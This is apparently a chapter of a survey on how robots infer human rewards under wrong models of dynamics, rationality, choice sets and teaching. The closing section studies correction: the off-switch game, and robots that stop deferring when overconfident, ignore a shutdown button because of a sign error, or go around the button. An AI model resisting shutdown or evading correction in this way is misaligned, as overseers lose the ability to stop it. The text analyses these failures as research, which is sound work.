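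If the robot instead thinks that crossing never causes a spill, its predictions do not depend on θ, so c is 0 and the theorem gives no limit.

### How loose the bound for false dynamics is

To use the theorem, one needs to know D. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on it for people whose beliefs about the dynamics differ from the robot's:

D ≤ 2|A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

|A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest size a reward can have, and Δ is the size of the disagreement. To find Δ, add up the differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities for each state and action, then take the largest total.

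This formula is correct in spirit but far too loose to be reassuring. With 5 actions, a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a disagreement of 0.1, it allows D to be as high as

2 × 5 × 1 × 0.1 / 0.1² = 100 nats

Divergence is measured in *nats* when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A robot that assumed the person chose at random among the 5 actions would have a divergence of at most ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. Even a robot with a completely wrong transition function could not reach 100 nats. The long-run values of two actions can differ by at most 20 in this setting, so at β = 1 the robot never gives any action a probability so low that D exceeds about 21 nats. Lowering the limit to 1 nat would require a disagreement of at most 0.001.

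In Ana's kitchen, the two beliefs about spills differ by 0.04 in total. With a maximum reward of 20, the formula that links D to the error in T gives an upper bound of 80 nats, about 4,000 times D's actual value of 0.020. This bound is too loose to be useful here, although the theorem that links D to the error in θ is useful. A similar formula for the discount factor is also too loose. With 5 actions and a maximum reward of 1, it gives a bound of 50 nats if the person's discount factor is 0.8 and the robot assumes 0.9.

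### What happened in the experiments

The formula is too loose to show that small errors about dynamics are harmless in practice, so the evidence for this comes from experiments. Hong and colleagues first used three small grids in which an agent could head for a distant goal with a reward of 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint with a reward of 1. The robot had to infer the goal's reward. Lava made the longer route dangerous, because 30% of moves went in an unintended direction.

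One simulated person underestimated how often moves went wrong, and so headed for the goal too readily. Another was short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. The error in the inferred reward grew with each bias, without sudden jumps, and its size depended on the layout of the grid. In one grid, the reward error rose especially quickly as beliefs about the dynamics got worse, but so did D, the divergence in behaviour. D was therefore a better guide to the reward error than the error in T was.

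The same pattern appeared in a version of Lunar Lander in which the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad. One simulated player had a false belief about how strongly the engines pushed the craft, and another had not finished learning the game.

Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all 10 and treated it as the true human policy. The robot began with a model of a near-optimal player, and the researchers gradually mixed in more of the imitation policy. The closer the mixture was to the imitation policy, the more accurately the robot inferred the pad's position.

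This is encouraging, but the test was easy because each improvement moved the robot's model directly towards the correct one. Researchers who don't know the correct model might improve theirs in most situations while making it worse in the ones that reveal what a person wants. Combining 10 people into one policy also hid the differences between them. In all of these experiments, the robot had to infer only one number and did not have to consider other rewards that could explain the same behaviour.

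### Why the results differ

The two sets of theorems are compatible because they answer different questions.

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues, positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | any function of state, action and next state | those described by θ |
| Distance | how differently two rewards rank policies | squared difference in θ |
| Rewards that fit equally well | may remain | ruled out by assumption |
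| Case considered | worst possible pair of true and inferred rewards | average over datasets |
| Result | no guarantee below 0.5 if T is wrong at all | average squared error at most (2/c) × D |

In the gamble, the size of the error depends heavily on which rewards the robot considers possible. Suppose the robot already knows that the bad outcome is worth −9 and has to infer only the value of the good one, which is really 11. The person knows that the good outcome has a 51% chance, so the gamble is worth 1.2 to them. The robot assumes even odds and concludes that the good outcome is worth 11.4, so a small error in the odds causes only a small error in the reward. If the robot had to infer both values, it could have concluded that the outcomes were worth −99 and 101.4, which also average 1.2 at even odds.

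A theorem about sets of rewards helps explain this. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends an earlier result to several agents who act together. It shows that for every reward that fits their behaviour under the true dynamics, *some* reward close to it fits under slightly wrong dynamics. If the data correctly show which actions the agents take, the gap between the two rewards is at most proportional to the error in the transition probabilities. In the gamble, for instance, outcomes worth 11 and −9 average 1.2 at odds of 51/49, and lowering both by 0.2 brings the average back to 1. The set of rewards that fit therefore moves only slightly when T changes slightly. But the set is large, and the robot cannot tell from the person's behaviour which reward in it is close to the true one.

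Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward fits the data best, because this is false in most real problems. They also object to measuring the distance between rewards by their squared difference, because rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are then very close but lead to opposite choices. Finally, they find the log-concavity condition opaque.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They regard identifiability as a separate question and suggest that future work use better measures of distance. They compared parameters instead of performance because a robot may use the reward in a new environment, and in some environments tiny differences in reward lead to large differences in outcome. They also give an example that violates the log-concavity condition. On a grid of nine squares, going up is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between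 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6, so as θ rises, going up becomes less attractive and then more attractive again. They warn that anyone who relies on their bound when the condition fails could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

### What a narrower set of rewards buys

Much of the damage comes from rewards that fit equally well, so one remedy is to restrict the set of rewards considered. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold for a restricted set. For example, if exactly one transition earns a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, so a wrong discount factor does no harm by that standard.

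A more common restriction, to rewards that depend on the state and the action but not on the next state, is less helpful. It rules out redistribution by itself, because different outcomes of the same action can't have separate rewards, but it still allows redistribution combined with shaping. In Ana's kitchen, suppose she gets an extra 8 for setting out across the rug and a penalty of 100 one step later if she is standing over a stain. With γ = 0.8 and a 10% chance of a spill, the expected discounted penalty is 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8, so the two cancel. If the chance of a spill is really 20%, the penalty term is 16, and the value of crossing the rug falls by 8.

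A restriction on the possible rewards must also include the true one. If Ana cares only about coffee and stains, a robot that knows this can infer θ fairly well even if its model of spills is slightly wrong. But if she takes the hallway to check on a sleeping child, the same restriction excludes her true reward. The restriction reduces the harm from a wrong T but makes the inference depend more on a list of possible rewards, which may also be wrong. Skalse and Abate suggest a weaker requirement, that the true reward need only be *likely* to belong to some set, such as simple rewards, which the robot searches first. If the robot's model is robust within that set, its inference will be accurate with the same high probability.

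Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that cannot see the full state. It estimates the state with a slightly wrong world model, then fits a reward to people's comparisons of behaviour. Their guarantee divides the error in the reward's parameters into a part that shrinks as people make more comparisons, a part caused by a technical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable, and a part caused by the wrong world model, which more comparisons do not remove.

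The guarantee assumes that the true dynamics belong to the family of models the learner considers (realizability) and that the learner's estimate is close to them. The influence of past states must also fade quickly, or errors in the learner's beliefs about the state can build up over time. Zolnouri and Cayci measure how quickly it fades with a number α, which must be below 1. The accumulated error is at most twice the error that each step can add when α = 0.5, and at most ten times that error when α = 0.9. Ana's kitchen does not satisfy α < 1 if stains are permanent, because a clean rug and a stained one never lead to the same next state while she waits.

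Another way to rule out rewards is to watch the same person under different dynamics. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer if the environments' transition probabilities are linearly independent. The reward can transfer even if it is not fully identified.

In the gamble, the robot can work out both rewards from what the gamble is worth to the person at two sets of odds. If it is worth 1 at 50/50 and 9 at 90/10, the outcomes must be worth 11 and −9. A moderate error in the odds now has a limited effect on the inferred rewards. If the second gamble really had odds of 85/15, it would be worth 8 to the person, and a robot that assumed 90/10 would infer rewards of 9.75 and −7.75.

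The two environments need to be very different, though. Suppose the robot sees one gamble with 50/50 odds, worth 1 to the person, and another, worth 1.2, that it believes is 52/48 but is really 51/49. The robot infers that the outcomes are worth 6 and −4. They are really worth 11 and −9, so a one-point error in the odds has roughly halved both values.

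## People with limited time and computation

The theorems about misspecification depend on how far a person's behaviour is from the robot's model, whatever the cause. But people who fall short of optimal behaviour for different reasons respond differently when their circumstances change. A robot that mistakes one reason for another can misjudge what they want.

### Three ways to miss the café

Carla wants a pastry on her way to work. Four steps from home she reaches a turning, with a kiosk one step to the left and a café four steps to the right. The café's pastry is worth 10 to her and the kiosk's is worth 6, but each step takes a tenth off the remaining value. At the turning, the café is therefore worth 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6 and the kiosk 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, so she should go to the café. She might still go to the kiosk, for any of three reasons.

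If Carla is noisily rational with β = 1, her errors are random, and she goes to the café on 76% of mornings and to the kiosk on the rest.

**Systematic bias.** Suppose instead that she discounts hyperbolically, dividing each reward by one plus the number of steps to it. At home, the café scores 10/9 ≈ 1.1 and the kiosk 6/6 = 1, so she sets out for the café. At the turning, the café scores 10/5 = 2 and the kiosk 6/2 = 3, so every morning she gives in to temptation and goes to the kiosk.

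**Limited planning.** Suppose she has no such bias but looks only three steps ahead. At the turning she never considers the café, so she goes to the kiosk every morning.

The biased Carla and the short-sighted Carla behave identically until something changes:

| | Today | Café's pastry is worth 20 | Café is one step nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | café on 76% of mornings | café on over 99.9% | café on 87% |
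| Bias | kiosk | café | kiosk |
| Limited planning | kiosk | kiosk | café |

A robot that allows only for random error will misjudge the short-sighted Carla. Suppose it knows that the kiosk's pastry is worth 6 and is unsure whether the café's is worth 10 or 6. Each trip to the kiosk is 3.4 times as likely if the café's pastry is worth 6 as if it is worth 10. After ten trips, the odds favour the false value of 6 by about 200,000 to 1.

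### Planners who stop searching early

One remedy is to put the limit into the behavioural model. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a person who alternates between planning and acting:

1. The person draws a random search budget, which is the largest number of states they will examine before moving.
2. They search from where they are, usually examining the most promising states first.
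3. When the budget runs out, they head for the state they picked last.
4. When they get there, or if something unexpected happens, they plan again with a new budget.

The robot keeps many guesses about the person, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each move the person makes, the robot gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it. It extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it, so it doesn't have to work out a full solution for every possible goal.

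In one test, a simulated character walks through a maze with three gems, locked doors and keys that work only once. The character uses its first key on a door near the blue gem, without realizing that it needs two other keys, and gets stuck. The method still infers that it wanted the blue gem. Eight people judged the goals in ten such walks, and the method's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their average judgement, compared with 0.51 for inference with a noisily rational model. In one walk, the noisily rational model kept favouring the wrong gem after the character had turned back, because it treated turning back as a fairly likely slip.

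Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured accuracy in four simulated environments. In two, the noisily rational method could not finish its calculations and did no better than chance, so they also tested a version that was given the observed walks in advance to guide its calculations. A quarter of the way through each walk, the search model identified the right goal more often than this version in three of the four environments, but three-quarters of the way through, it did so less often in all four. The search model's main advantage was therefore in guessing early and with little computation.

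The search model generated the suboptimal walks in these tests, which gave it an advantage. Three quarters of the way through walks by five real people, it identified the right goal 79% of the time in one environment and 73% in another.

### Inferring how far someone looked ahead

People differ in how much they think, and Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer this from their behaviour. They assume that people in a group share a reward R but differ in their computation budgets b:

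P(a | s, person) = Σ P(b | person) × P(a | s, R, b)

The sum runs over all possible budgets, such as looking one, two or twenty steps ahead. Computing it takes little work if the person's planning resembles an *anytime algorithm*, which gives a usable answer whenever it stops. A search twenty steps deep then produces the answers for the smaller depths on the way.

Jacob and colleagues give the example of someone in a maze who chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange one is hard to work out. A robot that knew how much planning this person can do could help with a hint at the start. The noisily rational model can't explain the switch if both routes are as good as before, because its predictions depend only on how good each action is, not on how hard that is to discover.

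They tested the model on simulated mazes, on a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours to a listener, and on human chess games. The table shows how often each model predicted the right move or colour.

| Task | Budget model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, with players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, with rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
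| Chess, with players grouped by rating | 44.2% | 43.8% |

The alternative to the budget model was a noisily rational model, except in chess, where it was a search model that varied how far players relied on their first instincts. The only large gain was in the mazes, where the budget model had generated the data. With real people, the gains were tiny and one result was worse. Since everyone in the chess games wanted to win, that test could not show whether the model helps a robot infer what people want. The inferred budgets did make sense, though, since they were larger for stronger chess players, when players faced stronger opponents, and in games that allowed more time per move.

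More recent methods make these models more flexible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets the planning depth vary between states while the reward stays the same. Its model of a person also includes an estimate of what lies beyond the planning horizon. This could matter for Carla, who may remember that the café is good without planning the whole route. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents goals as short computer programs instead of using a fixed list, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did. People may also save effort by gathering less information. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2020 method by Hoiles and colleagues that infers both a person's reward and how burdensome they find it to gather information.

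### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from planning

All these methods assume a lot about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a robot could learn this from behaviour as well. They argue that it could not, in five steps:

1. A person's behaviour π is the result of a reward R and a *planner* p, which is whatever procedure turns the reward into actions. In symbols, π = p(R).
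2. The robot observes only π. To be generous, suppose it knows what the person would do in every possible situation.
3. Every reward fits. For any R there is a planner that produces π, such as one that ignores R and always outputs π. So behaviour alone rules out no reward. Whatever the robot does, there is some reward for which its loss is at least half the largest possible.
4. Preferring simple explanations does not help. If the complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest program that produces it, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit.
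5. The sensible explanation is probably more complex than these absurd ones.

For Carla, the absurd explanations would be:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| nothing | she does what she does, whatever she wants |
| to do exactly what she does | she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| to avoid exactly what she does | she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

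The fourth step works because running any explanation that fits produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into one of the absurd explanations. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the absurd ones.

The fifth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that describing a person's biases exactly takes a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to work out a person's goals from their behaviour. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, it could be only slightly simpler than the absurd ones, because an absurd planner can contain the sensible explanation as a subroutine.

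The robot also can't rule out the opposite of the true reward. If Carla's behaviour fits a planner that maximizes a reward R, it fits one that minimizes −R equally well. The two planners are about equally long as programs, so the robot can't use simplicity to tell whether Carla likes pastries or hates them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that taking a program's running time into account does not help either. Their results depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short, but they consider such a language unreasonable.

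Evidence about the person's internal calculations might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who decides to call. She might want money and judge from the cards that she is winning. Or she might want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two calculations differ even though both lead her to call. To infer what she wants from them, an observer would have to know what each part of the calculation represented.

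### What extra assumptions buy

People routinely infer one another's goals, so they must use assumptions that do not come from behaviour alone. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well a robot could infer goals using a few such assumptions.

Their first assumption is that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough, because someone who pursues R in every task still looks like someone who does as badly as possible at −R. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the robot knows what the person wants in some tasks, as in the method of Reddy and colleagues.

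Shah and colleagues' robot used a neural network to imitate the person's planner. The network received a map and a reward and produced a policy. Once the network had learned how the person planned, the robot searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour. They tested this on grids of 14 by 14 squares with 12 kinds of simulated people. These included people who were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting, and a noisy version of each. They scored the robot by the share of the highest possible reward it would earn if it planned perfectly with the reward it inferred.

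| The robot's approach | Average score |
|---|---|
| learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| starts with a near-optimal planner, then adjusts planner and reward together | 86.4% |
| assumes that people are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| assumes that people are optimal | 67.0% |
| learns planner and reward together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Starting from a near-optimal planner was enough to raise the score from 2.6% to 86.4%.

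The network only approximated planning, which lowered its score. With optimal people, replacing it with an exact calculation raised the score to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases. Their data support this for the six kinds of people without noise, where the exact method always scored higher than both learning methods, even when people were biased. But it scored only about 9% for two of the noisy kinds, and its average over all 12 was 71.9%. A robot would have done better by learning if noise could not be ruled out. All the people in these tests were simulated, and real people may plan differently in different tasks.

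### When a known bias helps

Suppose a robot is trying to infer whether the café's pastry is worth 10 or 20 to Carla. A perfectly rational Carla would go to the café in both cases, so watching her would not show which value is right. The biased Carla goes to the kiosk if the pastry is worth 10 and to the café if it is worth 20, so a robot that accounted for her bias could infer the value from one trip.

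Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show that a robot can learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments, where a robot with the correct model of the person watched 30 actions at a time. Seven of the eight kinds helped the robot learn more at some degree of irrationality, and the exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. Other degrees made the robot learn less, so the result does not mean that irrationality usually helps.

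They found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, so the robot learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed overtook by going off the road, while the others merged. The robot initially assigned the true reward a probability of 25%. On average (geometric mean), this rose to about 50% after it watched the short-sighted drivers and stayed at 25% after it watched those who planned further ahead.

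This benefit depends on the robot knowing how people are irrational. When Chan and colleagues had a robot assume that biased people were noisily rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid most of this harm. Robots that knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than robots that assumed noisy rationality, as did robots that confused looking only a few steps ahead with discounting the future steeply.

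Assuming a completely different bias from the one a person has could be disastrous. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who underestimates the work a paper needs, starts it a month early expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A robot that attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

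### Options that nobody considered

The short-sighted Carla chooses as if the café did not exist. A robot that thinks she compared it with the kiosk is wrong about her *choice set*, the options she was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives a similar example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

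Freedman and colleagues simulated people who showed a robot the best route they could across a grid containing lava. The robot was sometimes wrong about which routes they could have shown it. The table gives the average reward it lost compared with a robot that knew their real options. The "best option" is the best route among those the people could have shown and those the robot thought they could have shown.

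| Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's list of options | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| yes | leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| yes | has all the real options and some false ones | −0.04 |
| yes | leaves out some real options and adds false ones | about 0 |
| no | has all the real options and some false ones | 0.23 |
| no | leaves out some real options and adds false ones | 2.06 |

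The errors were mild as long as the person could choose the best option. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real list with the robot's list turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either list and each error is as likely as its reverse.

The last row is much worse than the others, with a largest loss of 24.7. To see why, suppose a nurse likes soup best, then salad, then a sandwich, then crisps. The vending machine has only the sandwich and crisps, so she takes the sandwich. A robot that thinks she could also have had soup or salad wrongly infers that she prefers the sandwich to both, but correctly infers that she prefers it to crisps. If the robot also doesn't know about the crisps, everything it infers is wrong, because the sandwich is her least favorite of the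 options it thinks she had.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot in doubt should assume a long list of options. This makes the worst case less likely but would not help Carla's robot, whose list already has all her options and wrongly includes the café as well. It would need to find out whether she had considered the café. The robot can easily detect the opposite mistake, leaving out an option, because a person who chooses something not on its list proves the list wrong.

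### Teachers and people who just act

The optimal policy pair in CIRL relies on a human who teaches the robot and plans perfectly. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace her with a noisily rational one:

P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ) ∝ exp(βQ(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

Q now depends on the robot's belief b, which makes the problem circular. An action's value depends on what the robot will learn from it, which depends on how people choose their actions. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task, and at each step they find values and a belief update that are consistent with each other.

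In one example, a person wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects her to teach infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it makes soup. A robot that assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe does not infer this. In simulations with four recipes and β = 5, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the person taught and the robot expected it, and 46% of the time when neither did. At β = 1, the figures were 29% and 24%. The simulated people always followed the model that the robot assumed.

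In *Literal or Pedagogic Human*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching. They call someone who simply pursues their goal *literal* and someone who acts to inform a literal robot *pedagogic*. A literal robot assumes that people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that they are teaching.

Suppose a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass, and starts with even odds. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is forbidden, both use the pavement. When the robot sees someone on the pavement, it should be 67% sure that the grass is forbidden if the person is literal, and 100% sure if they are teaching. A robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal person will therefore be less sure than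 it should be. If it mistakes a literal person for a teacher, it will be certain that the grass is forbidden and will be wrong a third of the time.

Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the less costly one, in any game where both players receive the same payoff. From best to worst, allowing for ties, the four combinations are:

1. a teacher with a pedagogic robot
2. a teacher with a literal robot
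3. a literal person with a literal robot
4. a literal person with a pedagogic robot

The first combination is at least as good as the second because the pedagogic robot responds optimally to teachers. The second is at least as good as the third because teaching a literal robot does no worse than ignoring it. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal robot responds optimally to literal people.

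The robots were then tested on demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment. Each person crossed a grid of tiles in three colours. Stepping on some colours lost them points, and the robot had to infer which colours were safe. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The others also earned points for how well a learner did after seeing their route, and they often visited several safe colours or walked in loops to show that those colours were safe.

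The pedagogic robot did worst with literal people, as the theorem predicts. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, which the theorem does not predict. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that expecting people to teach brought no detectable benefit, even when they were trying to.

One reason may be that people teach in different ways, or not at all. The literal model described 30% of the would-be teachers better than the pedagogic model. When Milli and Dragan simulated a mixture of literal and pedagogic people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so real teachers must also have differed from the pedagogic model in other ways.

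Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's actions better did not help. Milli and Dragan use a small dataset to show that better predictions can even lead to worse inferences. In a version of their example, three people want tea and six want coffee. Two of the tea drinkers point left and one shrugs, while four of the coffee drinkers point right and two shrug. A robot whose model has the correct gesture frequencies, but which starts with even odds between tea and coffee, still gives even odds after a shrug. Another robot has the same prior, but its model wrongly assumes that two-thirds of coffee drinkers shrug. This model predicts gestures less well, but its error offsets the error in the prior, so after a shrug the robot gives coffee a two-thirds chance, which is correct for these nine people.

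## Accepting correction with a wrong model

A person whose robot has misunderstood her can still tell it to stop. A robot that is trying to help decides whether to obey by predicting what will happen if it does, and it makes that prediction with the same model that led it to misunderstand her.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this question in a small CIRL game about a single action. The robot can take the action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Waiting is a form of *deference*, which means letting the human decide whether an action goes ahead, and stopping when told to. The game treats acting without asking and disabling the off switch as the same move, because both take the decision away from the human.

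Suppose a robot is tidying Ana's study and finds a box of old papers. Throwing the box out is worth 10 to her if she thinks of the papers as clutter and −8 if she wants to keep them. The robot considers these equally likely. Leaving the box alone is worth 0. If Ana always makes the right decision, the robot's options are worth:

Acting: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1

Switching off: 0

Deferring: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

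Deferring is better by 4, because Ana stops the robot exactly when it would have thrown out something she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

This works only because Ana's decision depends on what the action is worth to her. If a faulty fuse cut the robot's power half the time, regardless of what was in the box, waiting would be worth only 0.5 and the robot would do better to act at once. A robot that treats Ana's decision like the faulty fuse has no reason to wait for her.

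### When the person can be wrong

Now suppose Ana is distracted and makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether or not she wants the papers. Deferring is then worth

0.5 × (1 − ε) × 10 + 0.5 × ε × (−8) = 5 − 9ε

This is more than 1, the value of acting, as long as ε is below 4/9 (about 44%), so an unsure robot will accept correction even from a very unreliable person.

A confident robot will not. If it is 99% sure that the papers are clutter, acting is worth 9.82 to it and deferring is worth 9.9 − 9.98ε, so it stops deferring once ε passes about 0.8%. The more confident it is, the fewer mistakes it tolerates:

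| Robot's probability that the papers are clutter | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2% |
| 99% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.08% |
| 100% | 0 |

Suppose the robot is 99% sure but should be only 50% sure, and Ana errs 5% of the time. It calculates that deferring is worth 9.40 and acting 9.82, so it throws out such boxes without asking. It expects Ana to gain 0.42 per box, but she loses 3.55, because acting is worth 1 and deferring would have been worth 4.55. A false belief about Ana's reliability can cause the same loss. If the robot correctly gives even odds but believes she decides at random, it values deferring at 0.5 and acting at 1, so it acts.

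Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the noisily rational model allows for this. It gives the chance that Ana lets an action worth U go ahead as 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). At β = 0.1, she would save 27% of the boxes of clutter and let the robot throw out 31% of the boxes she wanted, and deferring would still be worth about 2.4. For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

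gain from deferring = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

A person corrects a robot when she overrules its best guess about whether to take an action. Letting her do so is more useful when the robot is more uncertain about the action's value to her, and when her chance of allowing the action rises more steeply with that value. For deferring to be worthwhile, this benefit must exceed the loss the robot would expect if a device overruled it equally often but at random.

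A robot is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not let the toddler switch it off. Designers also cannot guarantee good behaviour by making every robot very uncertain. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but achieve less, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

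### What a disobedient robot can gain

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer interaction. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The rounds are separate problems, but θ stays the same, so the robot gradually learns what she wants from her orders. The *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward the robot earns, on average, than one that always obeys.

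If the robot has the correct posterior and takes the best action according to it, this advantage is never negative. The robot could always obey, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. Milli and colleagues prove that always obeying is optimal only if the human is rational. If she isn't, the robot gradually learns to carry out only the orders that a perfectly rational version of her would have given. The advantage eventually grows larger with people who make more mistakes, but it takes longer to appear because their orders contain less information about θ.

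All of this assumes a correct posterior. Milli and colleagues therefore also study a simpler robot that ignores its prior and picks the θ that makes the orders so far most likely (maximum likelihood). This robot takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β only rescales its estimate of the reward.

A robot that uses a prior lacks this protection. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the robot starts out 80% sure that a guest wants coffee. The guest orders tea. At β = 1, a guest who wants tea is 2.7 times as likely to order it as one who wants coffee. That isn't enough to overcome the prior, so the robot brings coffee. At β = 3, the guest who wants tea is 20 times as likely to order it, so the robot brings tea. The maximum-likelihood robot brings tea in both cases. It is also at least as likely to obey a person's first order as any other robot that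 acts on an estimate of θ, which gives people some protection while the robot knows little. But the result covers only errors about β. It still assumes that people are noisily rational, which Milli and colleagues acknowledge they are not.

### Orders that no hypothesis can explain

A robot whose model leaves out something its owner cares about may be unable to make sense of her orders. Suppose a shop sells three mugs, for £5, £10 and £15, and the robot thinks its owner cares only about price. If she likes low prices, the £5 mug is best for her, and if she likes high ones, the £15 mug is. She orders the £10 mug because it is blue. No preference about price makes that mug the single best choice, so the robot won't buy it, however many orders it has seen. A robot that also considered colour could explain the order and would obey.

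Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with 10 possible actions and a reward that depended on 10 features. Robots that were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, and still ended up with the largest possible advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

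They also propose a test for missing features, which uses a *burn-in* period:

1. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, such as the first ten.
2. For each order, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed on the basis of that estimate.
3. If it would have obeyed nearly all of them, it starts using its own judgement. Otherwise it goes on obeying.

The test works because a maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should obey nearly every first order. In the simulations, robots with missing features did better with the test than without it, and robots with all the features did equally well either way. An advantage of this test over other ways to detect a poor fit, described later, is that a robot that fails it falls back on obedience.

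### A sign error

Designers want an off switch mainly for robots with serious faults. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the fault is in the program that specifies how reward depends on θ.

In his game, the robot chooses between a modest action worth 1 and a bold action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the bold action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of robots, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. These robots calculate that the bold action is worth 2 or 54, so they take it whatever they believe about θ and whatever the human orders. Half of them, or 5% of all robots, get −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average, so the game is worth −1.05 even if everything else goes perfectly.

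Carey then adds a shutdown button that the human can press after the robot has chosen the bold action but before any harm occurs. A faulty robot ignores it because, although the robot is still uncertain about θ, carrying on is better than stopping under both of its hypotheses. It can therefore only interpret the order to shut down as a mistake.

If engineers hard-code the robot to obey that order, the human can tell every robot to take the modest action and shut down any that do not. She then earns 1 from the 90% of robots that work and 0 from the rest, for an average of 0.9. But this fix fails if the robot can avoid the point at which the button works, and Carey shows that the obvious ways of removing the incentive to do so are fragile:

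| Design | What a faulty robot does | Can the human expect to gain? |
|---|---|---|
| robot decides whether to obey the button | carries on | no |
| hard-coded to obey | shuts down | yes, 0.9 |
| hard-coded, with a way around the button | goes around it | no |
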